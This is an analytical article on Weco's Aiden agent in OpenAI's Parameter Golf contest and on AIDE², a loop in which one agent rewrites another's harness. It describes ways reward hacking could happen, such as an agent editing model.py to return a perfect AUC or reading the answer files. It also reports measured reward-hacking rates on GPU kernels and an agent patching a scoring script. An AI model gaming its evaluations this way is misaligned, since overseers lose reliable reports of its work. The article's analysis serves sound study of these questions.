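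The published code shows how an agent could still reward-hack under the strict interface, as Jiang acknowledged. Weco describes leakage between the two sets as "impossible by construction", but in a full run the agent is also allowed to edit `model.py`. That file receives the correct answers for the validation payments and returns the AUC that the evaluation script prints. A version that trained on those answers would score very well, and one that returned 1.0 would get a perfect score. The agent could also write code that opens the data files directly. Weco could fix the problem with `model.py` by having it return only its predictions, while the evaluation script, which the agent cannot edit, keeps the answers and calculates the score.

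## Aiden, AIDE² and Jiang's case for automating research

In his 2026 talk, Jiang told an audience of AI engineers that their work would change but not disappear. He argued that agents now do the searching, and that engineers will spend less time trying out changes and more time deciding what an agent should optimize.

Jiang expects autoresearch, meaning agents that run experiments and keep what works, to affect machine-learning research much as trained models affected software engineering. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on Twitter that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, "can write code better than you". Trained models did replace a lot of hand-written code, but software engineering survived, and training models became one of its best-paid specialties. He expects skill at execution to become common in research, and the judgment needed to design a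 good evaluation or codebase to become more valuable.

This argument addresses which skills will be valuable, but not how many people will be paid for them. In Jiang's example, a contest with about 1,000 participants, a bad design by the organisers could have wasted everyone's effort. The organisers were therefore important, but there were far fewer of them than participants.

Weco also has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells the search and relies on customers to supply the evaluation. Its marketing sometimes gives the agent a larger role than Jiang does. Weco describes Aiden, its newer agent, on a sign-up form as an "autonomous ML engineer" that works with a team by "proposing and testing its own ideas". Jiang, however, said that people came up with almost all the ideas behind Aiden's best-known results.

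### Aiden in Parameter Golf

Those results come from Parameter Golf, an eight-week contest that OpenAI ran in 2026, partly to recruit. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, entrants had to train a small language model in ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs and fit its weights and training code into 16 megabytes in total. The score was in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI's simple baseline scored 1.22.

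Aiden is an experimental system of several agents. It reads papers, other entrants' submissions and its own logs, then tests ideas privately. If a result follows the rules and the gain looks larger than noise, Aiden publishes it as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others can read and build on. It also revises its own prompts and tools as it works.

Aiden set seven of the contest's 47 accepted records in about 22 days, while the most successful human contributor set three. OpenAI reproduced every record, so this part of the result doesn't depend on Weco's measurements. OpenAI's write-up credits one of nine notable submissions to dexhunter, the account Aiden used, but doesn't name Aiden. That submission extended another participant's work on compressing model weights.

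OpenAI also reports that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents. Jiang is therefore comparing a largely autonomous system with people who mostly used agents themselves.

His other figures are harder to check:

| Jiang's figure | What he left unspecified |
|---|---|
| Aiden used at most 4% of the contest's compute | How Weco estimated other entrants' use (the figure covers only visible compute) |
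| Aiden's pull requests had an h-index of 10, against 7 for the next contributor | What counts as one pull request citing another |
| 28% of Aiden's submissions reached the leaderboard, about six times the average | Which submissions the average includes |
| Almost all of Aiden's ideas came from people | How Weco traced and counted them |

Aiden's h-index of 10 means that at least ten of its pull requests had at least ten citations each. Jiang takes this as a sign of influence, but entrants often started from the current leader's code, so anyone who set many records would tend to collect citations.

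The acceptance figure may understate Aiden's lead. Roughly 2,000 submissions produced 47 records, an overall rate of about 2.4%, and Aiden's 28% is nearly twelve times that. Jiang may have used a narrower set of submissions.

Split equally among the participants, the compute would come to 0.1% each, so Aiden may have used up to 40 times the average. It ran about 1,300 experiments on one machine with H100 GPUs, or one every 24 minutes. Jiang is right that it didn't win through massive parallelization, but using the machine for three weeks without interruption was still an advantage.

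Agents helped OpenAI by making experiments easier to run and spreading good ideas, but many submissions were small changes to leading entries. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and kept developing the same invalid approach. At times hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, and OpenAI built a bot to flag them for human review. Jiang says Aiden improved the signal-to-noise ratio, which is plausible because it seems to have filed only about 25 submissions.

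### How one record came about

Jiang traced one of the seven records step by step. Aiden began with a model that scored 1.0719 and added gated attention, an idea from a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team. Attention lets a language model use information from earlier parts of a text, and a gate is a learned control that can turn attention's output up or down.

| Version | Bits per byte | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
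| Starting model | 1.0719 | Yes |
| With gated attention | 1.0680 | No, over 16 MB |
| With gated attention and quantization | 1.0718 | Yes |
| With both and the CaseOps tokenizer | 1.0655 | Yes |

The gate's extra parameters pushed the model over the size limit. Aiden then used quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. This made the model small enough but erased almost all of the improvement, leaving a gain of 0.0001.

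The breakthrough came when another participant, romeerp, published CaseOps. A tokenizer splits text into the units a language model reads. CaseOps records capitalization with separate markers, so "The" and "the" can share a unit. Aiden combined CaseOps with the earlier changes, and after about five days of work the score fell to 1.0655.

Jiang attributes the jump to synergy among the three ideas. His chart also marks a community result at 1.0678. If that was CaseOps on a comparable model without Aiden's additions, those additions improved the result by 0.0023 in combination, compared with 0.0001 before. That would be good evidence of synergy, but only a direct test of CaseOps on Aiden's starting model would settle the question.

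The example fits Jiang's view that people supplied the ideas and the agent carried them out. He says execution is usually the bottleneck in research, and that Aiden picked up ideas people had abandoned as too hard to implement. But choosing which ideas to combine, and persisting with two that had produced almost no gain, is also part of a researcher's judgment, so the line between execution and judgment is less clear here than his slogan suggests.

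### AIDE²: one agent rewrites another

AIDE² applies the same kind of search to the agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs on a set of tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness and checks whether the new version does better. All five authors, including Jiang, work at Weco.

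The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, algorithms for difficult combinatorial problems, and agent harnesses. On each task the inner agent sees a public score while it works, then returns one program. Weco scores that program on hidden data and averages the results:

```
g(a) = (1/T) · Σ hidden score of agent a's program on task t,  for t = 1 … T
```

Here a is the agent and T is the number of tasks. An agent that returned programs with hidden scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks would get a grade of 0.7. In practice Weco runs each task several times and averages those scores too.

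Every agent gets the same dollar budget for a given task, which covers both the language model and the cost of running programs. A better grade therefore can't come from simply spending more. The outer loop works as follows:

```
1  grade the starting agent
2  repeat 99 times:
3      read the earlier agents and their grades
4      rewrite the best agent so far
5      run the new agent on every task and compute g
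6      if g is higher than before, make it the new best agent
```

The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of the original AIDE. Weco's production agent, hand-built over two years, did the rewriting. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The language models did not change during the run.

### The eight-day run

The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 agents, including AIDE₀. The loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the hand-built agent. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

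About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had beaten the current best on the public scores but not on the hidden ones, so using the hidden scores kept out some changes that only looked like progress. But the outer loop used the hidden scores to choose among 100 agents, so the winner's score of 0.778 is probably partly luck. The seven accepted changes added about 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise.

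The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests. Two others, FML-Bench and the 22 easier contests in MLE-bench, appeared earlier. On WeatherBench 2, the agent tries to improve a physics-based weather model, a type of problem absent from the selection tasks. The subscripts show the step at which an agent appeared, and the ranges are one standard error:

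| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Hand-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both new agents clearly improved on AIDE₀, but AIDE₈₅'s results against the hand-built agent varied by benchmark. AIDE₈₅ was far ahead on ALE-Bench, though the two years of engineering had helped so little there that even AIDE₀ scored slightly higher than the hand-built agent. AIDE₈₅ and the hand-built agent were effectively tied on FML-Bench, and AIDE₈₅'s lead on MLE-bench was about as large as the uncertainty.

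The most striking result was on WeatherBench 2, where AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same family of improvements in all three of their runs, while the other two agents found a comparable solution at most once each. This is only one task, but the consistency suggests that the new agents had learned something useful beyond the problems used to select them.

The gains also carried over to other language models. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ running Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, while AIDE₀ running the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796. Some of AIDE₀'s runs in this experiment ended early because its prompts outgrew the model's context window. On MLE-bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness.

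### What changed in the agent

AIDE₀ always improves the best program so far. AIDE₈₅ instead divides its attention among five drafting strategies, including a conservative one, an aggressive rewrite and an ensemble. It chooses among them with UCB1, a standard rule for deciding how often to try uncertain options. In its usual form, the rule picks the strategy with the highest value of:

```
average score + √(2 · ln(total tries) / tries of this strategy)
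```

Suppose one strategy has averaged 0.80 over 40 tries and another 0.70 over four. UCB1 gives them values of about 1.24 and 2.08, so it picks the second, which has a lower average but has been tried less. AIDE₈₅ uses UCB1 for 70% of these choices and a random draw weighted towards successful strategies for the rest. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best program with a different strategy. This gives it a way to escape the local optima that can trap AIDE's greedy policy.

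AIDE₈₅ also uses much shorter prompts. AIDE₀ includes the full code and output of every previous attempt when it drafts or improves a program, while AIDE₈₅ includes a compact summary. If at least 15% of its programs have crashed, it also includes up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. AIDE₈₅ used the savings to run more search steps.

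Part of this gain may only restore what the simplified starting agent had lost, since the original AIDE already condensed its history into notes. But the new agents' prompts were also at least 2.6 times shorter than the hand-built agent's, so the loop did more than undo the simplification. Weco did not test the changes separately, and its researchers acknowledge they don't know which ones matter.

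A scoring script for one task failed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ included a patch that stopped this. Weco notes that the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair looks legitimate, but it could have raised the agent's grade without improving its search, and Weco doesn't report how much of the gain came from the patch.

The run also seems to have reduced reward hacking. Weco tested the agents on GPU kernels, which the selection tasks did not include. Each agent tried to make a kernel fast in isolation, and Weco then put the kernel into a real training program. It counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel that had appeared faster then crashed or lost more than half its measured speedup.

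The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅. The hand-built agent also scored 39%. AIDE₈₅ did better than the hand-built agent by only three cases out of 38, which is too few to be sure of a real difference. The larger drop from AIDE₀ is more convincing. Weco never selected for this behaviour directly, but selecting on hidden scores favours programs that also perform well outside the test the agent can see.

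These results cast some doubt on Jiang's account of engineers' future. Designing a search policy and managing an agent's memory are fairly high-level engineering tasks, and AIDE² did both. Srikanth and colleagues write that automating such work shifts part of the bottleneck from expert effort to compute. People still chose the tasks, hidden tests and budgets, as Jiang would expect. They would also have to maintain the resulting agent, whose code Weco describes as complex and hard to interpret.

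### The ignition test

A better research agent may not be better at improving research agents. If it is, putting each new version in charge of the outer loop could accelerate progress. In the main run, the hand-built agent stayed in charge of that loop throughout.

Weco therefore ran what it calls an ignition test, which compared AIDE₄₇ with the hand-built agent in the outer loop. Both started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

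The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the hand-built agent. AIDE₄₇ approached its final level after about 20 steps, against about 40 for the hand-built agent, which might mean it learns faster. But the results varied between runs, and three runs per agent are too few to tell. Because of the cost, Weco didn't test the resulting agents on outside benchmarks, although it had done so after the main run.

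The test shows that AIDE₄₇ could serve as the improver without an obvious loss of performance, but it gives no evidence that AIDE² had produced a better one. Avoiding such a loss is necessary for a self-sustaining loop but not enough to make it accelerate.

### How the claim changed between July and September

Weco announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026 as the "First Evidence of Recursive Self-Improvement". The September paper has a plainer title and doesn't claim to be first. A summary of the July announcement by the consultancy Noqta (2026), in *AIDE²*, also gives somewhat different results:

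| | July announcement | September paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmarks | 3 | 4 |
| AIDE₈₅ against the hand-built agent | Better on all three | Equal or better on all four |
| Reward hacking, AIDE₀ | 63% | 55% |
| Reward hacking, AIDE₈₅ | 34% | 32% |
| Reward hacking, hand-built agent | 42% | 39% |
| Reduction in prompt size | 16-fold | 7-fold to about 50-fold |

The September paper doesn't explain why the reward-hacking rates changed. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 38, so Weco may have kept the same cases and changed how it ran or scored them. The improvement is smaller in the later version, but the three agents rank in the same order.

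The July account also listed three defences against reward hacking that the loop had devised, including a rule for discounting unusually high scores. In September, Weco reported that this rule had never changed which program the agent chose on the outside benchmarks. The July gains on MLE-bench, 0.053 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.042 for AIDE₈₅, closely match the September gains over AIDE₀. The September gains over the hand-built agent were only 0.022 and 0.014.

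Noqta's headline comparison, eight days against two years, is also misleading. The hand-built agent did the rewriting, so the eight-day run used the two years of work it was supposed to beat. The human engineers had to meet the requirements of a commercial product, while AIDE² only had to raise a grade.

In July, Weco said "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system", referring to the old idea that self-improving machines might quickly surpass people. It also called AIDE² "the worst version of itself we will ever see".

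### Was it the first?

Whether AIDE² was first depends on the definition. Four days before the announcement, Weco published a scale of recursive self-improvement, which iCompaas' *RSI Lab* summarises:

| Level | Weco's name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delegation | The system improves itself without help, but more slowly than people would improve it |
| 1 | Net positive | It improves itself more efficiently than people do |
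| 2 | Ignition | It becomes better at improving itself |
| 3 | Inflection | Its gains grow even though the effort stays fixed |

Weco claimed Level 1 for AIDE². It judged that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that rewrites its own code, was probably at Level 0. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may change itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with tests and keeps an archive of different versions.

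The older Darwin Gödel Machine is more recursive in one respect, because its agents modify themselves, whereas a separate agent made all the changes in AIDE²'s main run. Weco argues that AIDE² directly improved an agent's performance on AI research tasks and compared that agent with a human-built one. The Darwin Gödel Machine used coding ability as a proxy for the ability to improve itself. These are good reasons to consider AIDE² a stronger test of practical value, but they don't make it the first system of its kind. iCompaas also lists Google's AlphaEvolve, published in 2025, as a possible Level 1 system.

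An even closer predecessor, *Bilevel Autoresearch*, appeared in March 2026, four months before Weco's announcement. It describes an outer loop that reads the code and logs of an inner research loop, looks for bottlenecks and writes new search mechanisms for it. *Bilevel Autoresearch* reported improved performance and called the process recursive self-improvement. The September paper on AIDE² doesn't discuss it. Weco may have been first to combine this design with a fixed budget, hidden scores and a strong human-built baseline, but that is a narrower claim than the title of its July announcement suggests.

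Outside readers have also been cautious. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions. Wen (2026), in another survey with the same main title, concluded that some systems had improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study had established reliably accelerating self-improvement. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) noted in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that Weco claimed only Level 1 and that people still set the goals, evaluations and budgets.
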